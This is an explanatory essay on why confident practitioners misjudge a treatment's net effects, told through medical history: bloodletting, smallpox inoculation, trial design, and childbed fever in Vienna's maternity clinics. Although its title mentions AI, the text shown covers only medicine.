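# How confident practitioners misjudge a technology's net effects: the record of medicine and the case of AI

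## How a trusted practice can do net harm unnoticed

The net effect of a practice is all its benefits minus all its harms, compared with what would have happened without it. Practitioners never see this alternative, called the counterfactual. A doctor can watch a patient take a drug and recover, but cannot watch the same patient go without it. A whole profession of sincere, experienced people can therefore be wrong about whether its work helps. Medicine has the longest record of such mistakes and the most developed methods for finding them, so it is a useful guide to newer technologies whose net effects people dispute, such as artificial intelligence (AI).

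### Did medicine as a whole do more harm than good?

In *Bad medicine* (2006), David Wootton, a historian at the University of York, made the broadest charge, arguing that patients have believed in their doctors for the 2,400 years since Hippocrates and that "for 2300 years they were wrong". Sources differ on when medicine began to do more good than harm. Wootton dates the start of modern medical science to March 1865, when the surgeon Joseph Lister demonstrated antiseptic surgery, and holds that medicine could extend life by 1950. A library catalogue's summary of the book puts the end of net harm in the 1930s, while the University of York's *Medicine's heroes and villains* (2007) puts it at the arrival of antibiotics in the 1940s. The spread of about eighty years suggests that nobody calculated the date from data.

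In an 1860 address to the Massachusetts Medical Society, *Currents and Counter-Currents in Medical Science*, the Boston physician Oliver Wendell Holmes said he believed that if doctors threw nearly all their drugs into the sea, mankind would be better off and only the fishes would suffer. He excepted opium, wine, the anaesthetic vapours and a few drugs that worked against particular diseases. The next day the society's members voted nine to seven to disclaim responsibility for these views, in a resolution printed at the front of Holmes's pamphlet.

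A third version, attributed to the Harvard biochemist L. J. Henderson, is that a random patient with a random disease, seeing a random doctor, first had a better than even chance of gaining from the visit at some point between 1910 and 1912. The historian of science Steven Shapin repeats the remark in his London Review of Books review of Wootton's book, but says only that Henderson "was supposed to have" made it. It is a quip with no data behind it, and it is the wrong test of net effect because it counts the patients who gain and ignores how much each patient gains or loses. A drug that slightly soothes 90 patients in 100 and kills five would pass the test, while a drug that cures 40 and leaves the other 60 as they were would fail it despite doing a great deal of good.

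Shapin objected that Wootton had equated medicine with treatment, whereas doctors also advised people how to live and told the sick what was wrong with them and what would probably happen next. Patients were often sceptical about cures but kept paying, so presumably they felt they got something for their money. He also argued that progress since then has been real but patchy, better for appendicitis than for diabetes and better in London than in the favelas of São Paulo. Wootton replied in a letter that people also paid astrologers to find their stolen goods, and that being satisfied with the astrologer did not get the goods back.

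Wootton has the stronger argument here, at least about treatment. Good advice and an honest forecast are valuable, and Holmes thought society would need doctors for these even if every drug disappeared. But that value has to be counted alongside the effects of the drugs, and it is not evidence that the drugs helped.

Shapin also discussed the epidemiologist Thomas McKeown, whose *The role of medicine* (1976) argued that better food, better housing and changes in behaviour did far more than medical treatment to lengthen lives over the past three centuries. Historians still argue about this. Colgrove (2002) wrote in *The McKeown thesis* that later research had largely discredited McKeown's conclusions, while Shapin, four years later, thought the thesis had clearly survived some damaging criticism. Wootton accepts a good part of it. According to the University of York's account of his book,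 medical treatment accounted for only seven of the 35 years added to life expectancy in the twentieth century, and deaths from tuberculosis were falling before doctors could treat it. McKeown's argument is a reason not to credit doctors with every improvement that happened while they were practising, but it does not settle whether their earlier treatments killed people.

Nobody can calculate the net effect of all medicine in those centuries, because nobody knows how many patients received each treatment, how many of them died, and how many would have died anyway. Surgeons were also stitching wounds, setting bones and draining abscesses, all of which work. The claim that medicine did net harm is therefore a judgement, plausible for physicians' drugs and purges but much less well supported for everything that healers did. The history does establish the narrower claim that treatments with real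 harms and little or no benefit, bloodletting above all, kept the confidence of educated, well-meaning doctors and their patients for many centuries.

### Why experience misleads

Most sick people get better because the body repairs itself, and whatever they took last gets the credit. *Why do ineffective treatments seem helpful?* (Hartman, 2009), a review for practising clinicians, starts from this fact and adds that many complaints rise and fall around an average level, and that people go to the doctor when they feel worst. Someone whose back pain averages five on a ten-point scale will book an appointment in a week when it stands at eight. The following week it will probably be nearer five, with or without treatment. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and some researchers think it accounts for most of the improvement that doctors attribute to the placebo effect (the benefit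 of the experience of being cared for, whatever is in the pill).

The conversation between doctor and patient then makes both more certain that the treatment works. According to Hartman, a practitioner who has seen many recoveries expects another, and asks about it in a way that invites the patient to agree. The patient usually does, having paid for the treatment, hoped it would work, and come to like the doctor.

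Harm from a treatment is harder to see than benefit, because a patient's death can be blamed on the illness. Holmes observed that disease largely masks the injuries of over-medication, and asked how a physician could tell the exhaustion caused by a purge from the collapse caused by the illness. He quoted a colleague's opinion that one deadly "typhus" of an earlier generation in New England had often been caused by brandy and opium, the remedies of the day. He also complained that doctors counted only their favourable cases. To illustrate this, he retold Francis Bacon's story of a bystander at a temple hung with gifts from sailors who had made vows and survived shipwreck, who asked how many had made vows and drowned.

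A harmful practice can spread because of a plausible theory, even when no experience supports it. Benjamin Spock, whose *Baby and Child Care* sold millions of copies, reasoned that a baby sleeping on its back might vomit and choke, so he advised parents to put babies down on their stomachs. According to Testing Treatments' *Why treatment uncertainties should be addressed*, that advice led to tens of thousands of cot deaths. Theory can also lead sceptics to doubt a useful treatment. The same essay describes researchers who concluded from rat experiments that clot-dissolving drugs were pointless more than six hours after a heart attack. Trials that included such patients showed that the drugs could still help them.

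### Fifty fevers a year

A hypothetical example shows how little one careful doctor can learn from experience. Suppose 15% of patients with a certain fever die if untreated, and a popular remedy raises this to 20%. If a doctor gives the remedy to 50 patients a year, an average of ten will die, 2.5 more than without it. But the doctor will also see 40 grateful patients recover.

The doctor probably couldn't detect the harm by comparing results with a colleague who sees 50 similar patients and gives them nothing. The number of deaths among 50 patients varies from year to year by about as much as the difference between the two practices. In roughly three years out of ten, the doctor with the harmful remedy would lose no more patients than the colleague.

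A trial large enough to settle the matter needs about 900 patients in each group. The usual formula takes the two death rates, the gap between them, and two constants for how sure the researchers want to be:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.80) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 900

The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that if the remedy made no difference, chance alone would produce an apparent effect in one trial out of twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that if the remedy raises deaths from 15% to 20%, the trial has a four in five chance of detecting the increase. At 50 patients a year, one doctor would need 36 years to see the required 1,800 patients, and would have to leave half of them untreated. A thousand such doctors who gave the remedy to all their patients would cause 2,500 extra deaths every year.

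Numbers alone would not be enough, because the treated and untreated groups also have to be alike. Suppose the untreated patients are people too poor to pay a doctor, and that bad food and crowded rooms push their death rate to 25%. The treated patients die at 20%, but would have died at 15% without the remedy. The remedy seems to save five lives in every hundred when it actually kills five people. This is called confounding, where the groups differ in something other than the treatment that also affects the outcome.

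The historical argument about medicine includes a case where opposite patterns cancelled out in an average. Before about 1750, the families of English dukes, who could afford any doctor they liked, lived no longer than the general population. The economist Angus Deaton took this to mean that money could not yet buy any effective way of prolonging life. *Health inequality in Britain before 1750* (Kendall, Brown and colleagues, 2021) splits the deaths by age. Ducal children between five and fourteen mostly died less often than other children, while those under five died as often or more often. The paper attributes the deaths of the younger children mainly to aristocratic habits such as hiring wet nurses, which led mothers to bear children in very quick succession. Neither pattern isolates the effect of doctors, so the dukes are poor evidence that early medicine either helped or harmed.

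Randomisation deals with confounding by letting chance decide who gets the treatment. With enough patients, the two groups end up similar in wealth, strength and other traits, including ones nobody thought to measure. The historian Harry Marks (2008) describes an early American example, a study around 1929 of whether irradiation prevented colds. Its leader, James Doull, assigned volunteers by dice and insisted that nobody could swap groups afterwards. The ban on swapping matters as much as the dice, because the groups stop being comparable if doctors can move the patients they worry about.

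Blinding guards against people seeing what they hope to see, by keeping patients, doctors or the people who judge the results from knowing who received what. Hartman cites a rough 1951 football game between Dartmouth and Princeton. Students from both colleges later watched the same film of the game, and each side blamed the other team more than the recorded statistics justified. Drug trials guard against this kind of bias by using a sham treatment that looks like the real one. An untreated group can show how many people recover without the drug, but it cannot separate the drug's effect from the effect of hoping it will work.

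Randomisation does not remove two further traps, surrogate endpoints and selection effects. A surrogate endpoint is an easily measured result that stands in for the one that matters. If the fever remedy brought down every patient's temperature, a small trial would show this clearly within days, and doctors might reasonably expect fewer deaths to follow, but in the example there would be more. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when the people studied are not typical of those the claim is about. Suppose the doctor also starts giving the remedy to another 50 people a year whose fevers are too mild to kill them. Ten deaths among 100 patients is a death rate of 10%, which looks better than the 15% expected of serious fevers left alone, even though the remedy is as deadly as before for people who are seriously ill.

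### How well doctors estimate benefit and harm

Modern clinicians have thousands of trials to draw on, but their estimates are still poor. *Clinicians' Expectations of the Benefits and Harms of Treatments, Screening, and Tests* (Hoffmann and Del Mar, 2017) covers 48 studies in which 13,011 clinicians gave numerical estimates of the effects of treatments and tests. Where researchers could compare the estimates with a correct figure, most participants got the benefit right for 3 of 28 outcomes and the harm right for 9 of 69.

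The errors tended to make interventions look better than they were. Of 22 benefit outcomes with data on the direction of error, most clinicians overestimated the benefit for seven and underestimated it for two. Of 58 harm outcomes, most underestimated the harm for 20 and overestimated it for three. The American Medical Association's *Clinicians often misestimate interventions’ harms, benefits* gives two examples: more than 90% of respondents underestimated the risk of fatal cancer from a bone scan, and more than 60% overestimated how much antibiotics relieve the pain of tonsillitis.

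Clinicians in Hoffmann and Del Mar's review tended to overestimate benefits and underestimate harms, but for more than half of the outcomes neither overestimates nor underestimates were in the majority. The tendency may also depend on what doctors get to see. A later survey of British general practitioners, *GPs’ understanding of the benefits and harms of treatments for long-term conditions*, found that they overestimated both benefits and harms, possibly because family doctors follow the same patients for years and hear about the side effects. Hoffmann and Del Mar did not examine how the errors in their review affected patients, so they did not establish that the errors caused harm. The review is still reason to treat a clinician's confident estimate as weak evidence, even when better evidence has been published.

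### When no trial is needed

Some effects are so large that experience is enough to establish them. Doctors accepted that ether put patients to sleep without a randomised trial. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, tried to define when an effect is large enough. One of their examples is a child with a plastic bead stuck high in one nostril. The bead had not moved for perhaps two hours, or 720 ten-second periods. The mother then closed the clear nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came loose in under ten seconds. To avoid dividing by zero, Glasziou and colleagues counted half a spontaneous cure in those two hours, which made the success rate with the technique 1,440 times the rate without it. A single success could still have been luck that someone chose to report, so they looked for a series of cases and found one in which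 the method worked for 15 of 19 children. They thought this was enough to recommend it.

Their rule of thumb requires a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time, and an outcome at least ten times as frequent with the treatment as without it, or the reverse. The figure of ten comes from simulations and from comparisons between control groups, which suggest that confounding can rarely create a ratio beyond five or ten. They offer it as a judgement that needs more testing. The rule works best where the untreated course is predictable, as with a birthmark that has not changed for ten years, rather than asthma or depression, which come and go. Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023), in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine*, describe the extreme case, where a control group adds nothing because nearly everyone dies quickly without treatment.

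The rule helps people avoid doubting good treatments needlessly and identify the claims that do deserve doubt. Doctors once believed that hormone replacement therapy protected women's hearts, based on non-randomised studies with ratios of about two. The ratio for the imaginary fever remedy is 20 to 15, or 1.33. Doctors cannot rely on experience to detect a harm or a benefit of that size, although a remedy that killed nearly every patient would be discredited within a month.

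When a harmful outcome is rare, practitioners can fail to notice even a tenfold increase in it. If a drug raised the risk of sudden death from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, a doctor who prescribed it to 50 new patients a year would expect to see one such death every twenty years.

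## Bloodletting and smallpox inoculation

European and American doctors trusted bloodletting for centuries, and many attacked smallpox inoculation as reckless when it reached them in the 1720s. Long before randomised trials, a few people compared death rates with and without each practice. Death rates were much lower with inoculation on both sides of the Atlantic. The figures for bloodletting conflicted, but they gave little support to the belief that it saved lives.

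### A trusted treatment

Doctors bled feverish patients to draw off excess heat and foul matter. In early nineteenth-century Paris, the physician François Broussais based the practice on a new theory that every fever came from an inflamed organ. He put leeches on the skin over that organ, so a patient with pneumonia might have a chest covered in them. In 1833 France imported 42 million leeches for medical use, more than one for every inhabitant.

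Benjamin Rush, a signer of the Declaration of Independence and one of the best-known physicians in the United States, based his confidence in his remedies on what he saw in his own patients. When yellow fever struck Philadelphia in 1793, he treated thousands of people with strong purges and heavy bleeding. Thomas (1969), in *Experiment Versus Authority*, quotes Rush on the "sublime joy" he felt at the success of his remedies, which he called "the triumph of a principle in medicine". On 10 September Rush thanked God in his notebook that he had lost none of the hundred patients he had visited or prescribed for that day. This was very weak evidence that his remedies worked, because someone with a fatal case of yellow fever would not usually die on the day the doctor called.

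Rush sincerely believed in his treatment and took it himself when he caught the fever. He had stayed in the city when others fled, and he lost his sister and three apprentices to it. According to Thomas, Rush does not seem to have thought of testing his theory, and attacks from other doctors only made him more assertive.

Thomas contrasts him with James Lind, an obscure naval surgeon. In 1747 Lind chose twelve sailors with scurvy, as alike as he could find, gave them the same diet, and tried each of six remedies on two of them. The two who ate oranges and lemons improved fastest, and one was fit for duty after six days. The Royal Navy did not order fruit juice for its sailors until 1795, so doctors could be slow to adopt good remedies as well as to drop bad ones.

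### Counting deaths after bleeding

In the seventeenth century, the Flemish physician Jan Baptist van Helmont proposed testing bloodletting with a randomised comparison of fever patients treated with and without it. Brabin (2021), in *The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia*, found no record that anyone carried out the test.

Alexander Lesassier Hamilton, a British military surgeon, reported a comparison of treatment with and without bloodletting at the end of his 1816 Edinburgh medical thesis. He wrote that during the war against Napoleon's armies in Spain and Portugal, he and two colleagues had divided 366 sick soldiers between them by taking new arrivals in rotation. Hamilton and a Mr Anderson never bled anyone, and Hamilton lost four patients and Anderson two. The third surgeon bled his patients and lost 35. With 122 men per surgeon, the death rate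 was 29% with bleeding and 2.5% without.

If the experiment took place, it was a very good one for its time. Rotation made it hard for a surgeon to pick the patients most likely to live, and the soldiers received, as nearly as possible, the same care and comforts. The main weakness is that only one surgeon bled his patients, so the harm from anything else he did badly would be attributed to bleeding. But a nearly twelvefold difference is larger than confounding usually produces.

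Hamilton's experiment may never have happened. His biographer, the historian Lisa Rosner, thinks the account is almost certainly a fabrication. His detailed diaries do not mention the experiment, and he was unreliable in his dealings with creditors, colleagues and numerous lovers. Others see no strong reason to doubt him, because he kept meticulous records of his patients and his superiors publicly commended his hospital work. The thesis itself cannot settle the question. The size of the reported effect is another reason for caution, since later hospital counts of bleeding in pneumonia found nothing like it.

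Other counts favoured bloodletting. In 1806 a doctor named Sutton compared death rates under no, moderate and copious bleeding, for the same disease in the same hospital, and found that patients did better the more they were bled. According to *The introduction of numerical methods to assess the effects of medical interventions* (Tröhler, 2010), Sutton's book launched a revival of bloodletting. Counting could mislead doctors as badly as memory if they had no way to make the groups they compared alike.

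Pierre Louis, a Paris physician who doubted Broussais, studied bloodletting more carefully. From years of hospital records he selected 77 pneumonia patients who had all been in perfect health before they fell ill. Doctors had bled 41 of them during the first four days of the illness and the other 36 between the fifth day and the ninth. Of the patients bled early, 44% died, compared with 25% of those bled late. Louis called the result "startling and apparently absurd".

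Louis compared patients bled early with patients bled late, so his figures cannot show how patients would have fared without bleeding. If bleeding had killed one patient in ten regardless of when it was done, both groups would have suffered equally and the comparison would not have revealed the harm.

Louis's groups also differed in ways that made early bleeding look worse than it was. Patients had to survive until the fifth day to enter the late group, so the quickest deaths could only count against early bleeding. Some in the late group may already have passed the worst of the illness. Louis considered this, but found no difference in the severity of symptoms between the groups. He found that nearly twice as many patients over fifty had been bled early as late, and wrote that this must have greatly affected the death rates. Brabin adds that doctors may have bled the sickest patients soonest.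 With only 77 patients, chance would produce a difference of that size about seven times in a hundred.

The result still counted against the belief that bleeding stopped pneumonia, because the patients bled earliest should then have done best. Early bleeding did seem to shorten the illness by about three days. A doctor who looked mainly at convalescents would have found this encouraging, but early bleeding might have killed the frailest patients, leaving survivors who would have recovered quickly anyway.

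Louis concluded that bloodletting was useful within narrow limits. He recommended it for severe inflammation of an important organ and preferred the lancet to leeches. He also described a better experiment than his own, in which doctors would choose patients "indiscriminately" and give one treatment to five hundred of them and another to five hundred more.

In 1849 Józef Dietl, a physician in Vienna, published the comparison that Louis could not make. Of 85 pneumonia patients who were bled, 17 (20%) died. Of 189 who received only a regulated diet, about 14 (7%) died. Another 106 took tartar emetic, an antimony compound that causes vomiting. Brabin counts 36 deaths among all the patients Dietl did not bleed, which leaves about 22 (21%) in the emetic group. Patients given the emetic died about as often as those who were bled, and patients who received neither treatment died much less often.

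Defenders of bleeding had reasonable objections. The Philadelphia physician Henry Hartshorne complained in *Pneumonia*, a paper he read in 1888, that Dietl gave too few details about the patients who died for anyone to compare them with other doctors' patients. He also assumed that the bleedings had been large and repeated, in which case the results showed nothing about moderate bleeding. Brabin's summary supports him on this, and lists only seven of the 85 bled patients as uncomplicated cases. Hartshorne also noted that when a Vienna hospital treated pneumonia without bleeding in 1856, a quarter of the men and more than a third of the women died.

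Attempts to settle the matter by pooling many doctors' results gave opposite answers. Hartshorne used figures from a British review of 1858 and found that 9.0% of bled patients had died, against 10.3% of the others. Brabin used a different selection of hospitals and found that 19.9% of 2,648 bled patients had died, against 12.8% of 3,486 others. Nearly half the deaths in Brabin's bled group come from the Edinburgh series of John Hughes Bennett, a leading critic of bleeding. Without Bennett's patients in either group, the rates would be 14.7% for bled patients and 13.2% for the others.

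Magnus Huss's patients in Stockholm allow a more reliable comparison because they were all at one hospital under one physician. In the years when he bled them, 11.5% died, compared with 10.2% in the following years, when he did not. A change in the patients or in their other care could still explain this difference.

These counts cannot establish that moderate bleeding killed people with pneumonia. Brabin thinks early, moderate bleeding may have helped some of them by depriving bacteria of iron, and notes that nobody has run a randomised trial. But a large benefit is hard to reconcile with the figures from Paris, Vienna and Stockholm. The case against heavy bleeding is stronger because it also rests on what blood loss does to the body. Doctors often took one to three litres, enough to leave a sick person dehydrated, anaemic and short of oxygen.

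### Why doctors kept bleeding

Bleeding relieved some symptoms, and patients who recovered afterwards seemed to confirm that it worked. Even Bennett allowed small bleedings to ease severe breathlessness and pain. Doctors who saw a gasping patient breathe more easily after being bled were seeing a real effect, but that relief did not show that bleeding improved the patient's chance of survival.

Louis's method also threatened doctors' idea of their profession. If a physician had to defer to tables of deaths over his own judgement at the bedside, his training and experience were worth less than he had thought. Brabin adds that medicine had no accepted procedure for questioning an established practice. Louis could publish his figures, but no one was responsible for deciding whether they were good enough to change practice.

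When doctors stopped bleeding patients in the middle of the century, some maintained that the earlier practice had been right. William Alison, an eminent Edinburgh professor, argued that diseases had changed their type and that patients no longer tolerated bleeding as well. Bennett replied that doctors now understood inflammation better. Alison answered that if Bennett's pathology implied that most practitioners had treated patients on a false principle, that was more reason to doubt the pathology than the practice. Evidence can hardly count against a treatment if doctors' widespread belief in it counts as proof.

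Hartshorne thought more patients were dying because doctors had moved away from bleeding, and he cited death rates as evidence. In the United States Army, 9% of pneumonia patients died between 1840 and 1854, and 15% between 1855 and 1859, as the new practice spread. At the Pennsylvania Hospital, one of 16 patients died in the mid-1840s, five of 27 in the mid-1860s and 29 of 93 in the mid-1880s. He inferred that the new treatment left out something useful, added something harmful, or both.

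He was right to ask, because a profession that drops a treatment should check what happens next. But patients forty years apart can differ in age, health and how ill they are when they reach a hospital. One more death in the 1840s would also have doubled the first rate. Many doctors replaced bleeding with alcohol, given as a stimulant, so a real increase in deaths might have come from the alcohol.

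Doctors continued to narrow their use of bloodletting for decades. William Osler's standard textbook of 1892 still advised taking about half a litre of blood in pneumonia. Several later editions kept the advice, until 1947, by then as a way to relieve pressure in the veins when the heart was failing. Restricting a treatment to the few patients it might help is a reasonable response to weak evidence, but doctors did this long after they had bled enormous numbers of other people.

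### Distrust of nearly all treatment

Some physicians concluded that hardly any treatment worked, a view called therapeutic nihilism and associated especially with Vienna. Josef Skoda, who taught there, thought that about one in eight pneumonia patients died whatever the treatment. His own results show how easily a doctor could have concluded that the treatment mattered. According to Hartshorne, in 1840 Skoda treated 64 women with large bleedings and tartar emetic and lost only one, but so many of his male patients died that year that his overall death rate was still one in eight.

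If patients died at the same rate under every treatment, it made sense to choose the gentlest. Doctors called this expectancy, which meant rest, food and waiting for the illness to pass. Holmes's wish to throw most drugs into the sea came from the same doubt about treatment. Expectancy was often good advice for patients who would otherwise have been bled and made to vomit.

But nihilism as a general belief was no better tested than Rush's faith in bleeding. Lind's oranges and lemons cured scurvy. In 1783 the London physician John Millar published a table in which Peruvian bark, the source of quinine, did better against fevers than bleeding and purging. A doctor who withheld citrus or bark because so many other remedies had failed would also have harmed patients. This is overcorrection, where people abandon or restrict a practice so far that doing so causes harm.

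### Inoculation in Boston

Smallpox inoculation meant putting pus from a smallpox blister into a small cut in a healthy person's skin. It usually caused a mild case of smallpox, and survivors were then immune. It was riskier than vaccination with cowpox, which Edward Jenner introduced in 1796, because patients could die of the smallpox it gave them.

The Puritan minister Cotton Mather heard of inoculation from an African man enslaved in his household, and then read reports of it from the Ottoman Empire in the journal of the Royal Society, Britain's leading scientific body. When smallpox broke out in Boston in 1721, Mather urged the town's doctors to try it. Only Zabdiel Boylston agreed. He began with his own son and two people he enslaved. In the furious quarrel that followed, leading ministers defended the procedure and most doctors opposed it.

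Boylston and Williams (2008), in *Zabdiel Boylston's evaluation of inoculation against smallpox*, give the final count for the epidemic. Natural smallpox killed 844 of the 5,759 people who caught it, or 14.7%. Of 282 people infected by inoculation, six died, or 2.1%. Boylston treated 247 of the 282 himself, and if all six deaths were among his patients, his death rate was 2.4%.

Anyone who did this sum midway through the epidemic would have got it wrong. Newspaper extracts in the National Humanities Center's *Vaccinate for Smallpox?* include a house-by-house survey from early October 1721, which counted 2,757 people who had fallen ill and 203 burials. That suggests a death rate of about 7%, half the final rate, but around a thousand of those who had fallen ill were still sick.

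### Jurin's tables

In England the idea of comparing death rates came from Thomas Nettleton, a Yorkshire physician who had inoculated about sixty people without a death. James Jurin, a physician, mathematician and secretary of the Royal Society, adopted it. Hektoen International (2017) gives the figures for his first comparison, and *James Jurin*, an essay in the James Lind Library, describes how Jurin and his successor, John Gaspar Scheuchzer, extended it until 1729.

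| Count | Deaths from natural smallpox | Deaths after inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| England, Jurin's first comparison | 856 of 4,626 (18.5%) | 2 of 182 (1.1%) |
| Boston, 1721–22 | 844 of 5,759 (14.7%) | 6 of 282 (2.1%) |
| England, final tally of 1729 | 3,008 of 18,229 (16.5%) | 17 of 845 (2.0%) |

Jurin favoured inoculation, but he worked in a way that let opponents check his results. He counted only deaths, since doctors could dispute whether a case was mild. He asked his correspondents for every person they had inoculated, not only the successes, and kept the names so that others could investigate later. When it was unclear whether someone had died from inoculation or from smallpox caught at the same time, he counted the death against inoculation. He also published the details of disputed cases, with tables showing how the risk changed if readers judged them differently.

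He also saw that healthy people should compare the risk of inoculation with their lifetime risk of dying of smallpox, rather than with the death rate among those who caught it, because they might never catch it. He estimated the lifetime risk from London's published lists of deaths, in which smallpox accounted for about one death in fourteen, or 7%. After he removed deaths from conditions that killed only very young children, most of whom had never been exposed to smallpox, the figure was almost 12%. A Londoner who chose inoculation therefore accepted an immediate risk of about 2% instead of a lifetime risk of 7% to 12%.

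Isaac Massey, a London apothecary, objected in 1723 that inoculated patients and those who caught smallpox naturally were not alike. Inoculators chose healthy people and looked after them, while he believed that at least half of those who died of smallpox in London were poor and helpless. Tröhler quotes him as saying that for a fair comparison, the patients' circumstances "must and ought to be as near as may be on a Par". Massey thought that with equal care only about one natural case in forty would be fatal. If so, natural smallpox would have been hardly more dangerous than inoculation.

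The principle was right, and Louis would later insist on it, but the figure of one in forty was a guess. The eightfold difference in the final English tally is slightly below the tenfold difference that Glasziou and colleagues suggest for ruling out confounding, so the tally alone leaves a little room for doubt. But there was other evidence. In Boston, where different people did the inoculating, the difference was sevenfold, and Boylston stressed in the title of his book that he had treated people "of all ages and constitutions". In London, six condemned prisoners had accepted inoculation in return for a pardon, and all survived. One of them then nursed a child with smallpox and shared the child's bed for six weeks without falling ill.

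Later epidemics gave similar results. Benjamin Franklin reported that in Boston in the early 1750s, smallpox killed 8.9% of white patients who caught it naturally and 1.2% of those who were inoculated. Among Black patients the rates were 12.8% and 5.0%, a smaller relative reduction, though only 139 of them had been inoculated.

### What the critics got right

William Douglass, the physician who led the opposition to inoculation in Boston, is often remembered simply as the man who was wrong about it, and parts of his *Inoculation of the Small Pox As practised in Boston* (1722) justify that reputation. He dismissed accurate accounts of the practice from Africans because he considered Africans liars. He warned of lingering diseases from the inoculation sores on very little evidence. He also underestimated the death rate from ordinary smallpox, which he believed killed no more than one patient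 in ten.

Much of the rest was sound criticism of how Mather and Boylston had behaved. Douglass showed that Mather's summary of the Ottoman reports had toned down their warnings. One author wrote that the operation had almost never proved fatal, but Mather wrote of almost no "ill consequences", which hid the possibility of death. Inoculation's promoters had first promised that it was not infectious, caused few pustules and never killed. Douglass complained that they dropped each claim as it failed and went on defending the others. He also feared that pus from one patient could carry other diseases into the next, a real danger that even his opponents came to admit.

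He also asked for better evidence. He wrote that the promoters should have tested inoculation on the young and healthy first, and that the government should have recorded each person's name before the operation, so that the public could learn who died and how the survivors fared in later years. He accepted experiments in principle, writing "the more Tryals the more Light", and conceded that inoculated smallpox seemed milder and less deadly than the natural kind.

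Douglass's most important objection was that inoculated people could infect others, which is true. Historic Bostons' *Anti-Vaxxers and the smallpox debate of 1721* reprints a July 1721 statement in which Boston doctors had already warned that the practice "tends to spread and continue the infection". Douglass said Boylston had begun inoculating in the heart of the town, where there was no infection, and had let his patients walk about with running sores. He blamed inoculation for many deaths among people who had never agreed to it.

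The Boston death rates, 2.1% for inoculation and 14.7% for smallpox caught naturally, give a rough idea of how much infection spread by inoculated people could matter. Inoculation lowered a person's own risk of death as long as their chance of otherwise catching smallpox was more than about one in seven (2.1 ÷ 14.7). In a bad epidemic, up to 60% of a port's population might fall ill. Inoculating 100 people who each faced that risk would prevent about 8.8 deaths and cause 2.1, saving nearly seven lives. But if those 100 people then infected about 45 others who would otherwise have escaped the disease, the extra deaths would cancel the saving.

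Neither Boylston's figures nor Jurin's could show such a spillover, an effect on people who did not receive the treatment. Someone who caught smallpox from an inoculated neighbour and died would be counted as a natural case. At the height of the epidemic there were probably few such deaths, because most people would have been exposed to the disease anyway. In a town that smallpox had not reached, such deaths could have outnumbered the lives saved. The remedy was to isolate inoculated patients until they stopped being infectious, and Douglass had faulted the promoters for not doing this.

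When smallpox returned to Boston in 1730, Douglass was among the doctors offering inoculation. An anonymous supporter of Boylston replied to Douglass's latest pamphlet in *A Letter to Doctor Zabdiel Boylston*, mocking his grammar and manners. But the writer gave ground on contagion, conceding that it was "pernicious to inoculate and spread the Infection" where only two or three people in a town had smallpox and it was unlikely to spread.

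## Maternity hospitals and childbed fever

In the maternity hospitals of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, doctors often spread childbed fever, now called puerperal sepsis. In this disease, bacteria enter through the womb around the time of birth and can poison the whole body. Cities and universities founded these hospitals to shelter poor women in labour and to train doctors and midwives, but in many of them, mothers died several times as often as mothers who gave birth at home.

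Medical men who took up midwifery in the eighteenth century had promised to save the women and babies whom "ignorant" midwives were losing. The historian Schlumbohm (2013), in *Saving Mothers’ and Children’s Lives?*, checked this promise against the records of the university hospital at Göttingen. Its director from 1792, Friedrich Osiander, used forceps in 40% of deliveries and was sure that his skill saved many children. Among babies of normal weight, 9.5% of those he delivered with forceps were stillborn or died in the hospital, compared with 4.7% of those born naturally. Osiander may have used forceps more often when a baby was already in danger, but he admitted that he used them mostly to shorten labour or to let students practise.

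### Two clinics in one hospital

The General Hospital in Vienna had one of the largest maternity departments in the world. Stang, Standl and Poole (2022), in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, re-analysed its records and found that in a typical year between 1784 and 1822, fewer than 1% of the mothers died. In 1823 the hospital introduced pathological anatomy, the study of disease by dissecting the dead. The mothers' death rate then rose, reaching 12.1% by 1842.

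From about 1840, doctors and medical students staffed one of the hospital's two maternity clinics, while midwives and their pupils staffed the other. The figures usually quoted for 1840 to 1846 are 98.4 deaths per 1,000 births in the doctors' clinic and 36.2 in the midwives' clinic.

A woman's clinic depended on when she arrived. The midwives' clinic took all new arrivals for 24 hours starting at 4 p.m. on Sundays, Tuesdays and Thursdays, and the doctors' clinic took them the rest of the time. This made Vienna a natural experiment, a situation in which circumstances divide people almost as fairly as chance would. Both groups came from the same city to the same hospital in the same weeks, so bad weather or an epidemic in the city should have affected them equally.

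The division of patients was not perfectly fair, because women in Vienna feared the doctors' clinic and some timed their arrival to avoid it. If healthier women found it easier to do this, the doctors were left with weaker patients. Nobody recorded the women's health on admission, so Stang and colleagues could not correct for any such difference. But another flaw in the records made the doctors' clinic look safer than it was. When childbed fever was at its worst, the clinic moved its sick patients to other wards, and their deaths there were not included in its death count. In May 1841 it admitted 255 women and may have moved 60 to 80 of them.

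### What Semmelweis ruled out

Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian physician, became first assistant in the doctors' clinic in July 1846 and began looking for the difference between the two clinics. Many physicians blamed childbed fever on influences from the air, the earth or the heavens, but these should have harmed both clinics alike. Others thought shame or fear made women ill. A priest walked through the doctors' clinic ringing a bell on his way to the dying. Semmelweis asked him to stop, but the death rate did not change. Semmelweis also had women give birth lying on their sides, as they did in the midwives' clinic, because at first this seemed the only important difference.

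Deaths in the doctors' clinic peaked in December at about twice their lowest level, which seemed to support the theories that blamed the weather. Semmelweis pointed out that more students attended in winter. They also practised surgery on corpses before the four o'clock ward round in winter, and after it in summer.

He also rejected overcrowding as a cause, because his tables showed no fall in the death rate when the clinic was less full. He was probably wrong, since Stang and colleagues found that, in periods without mass transfers of sick women, the death rate rose with the number of patients. The deaths missing from the earlier records may have hidden this pattern from him.

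Other clues pointed to the doctors' examinations. In the doctors' clinic, nearly all women who had a slow first stage of labour later fell ill, while in the midwives' clinic a slow first stage had no such effect. Semmelweis estimated that a woman who spent three days in this stage would be examined internally at least 30 times. Women who gave birth in the street on the way to the hospital fell ill less often, and students had little reason to examine them.

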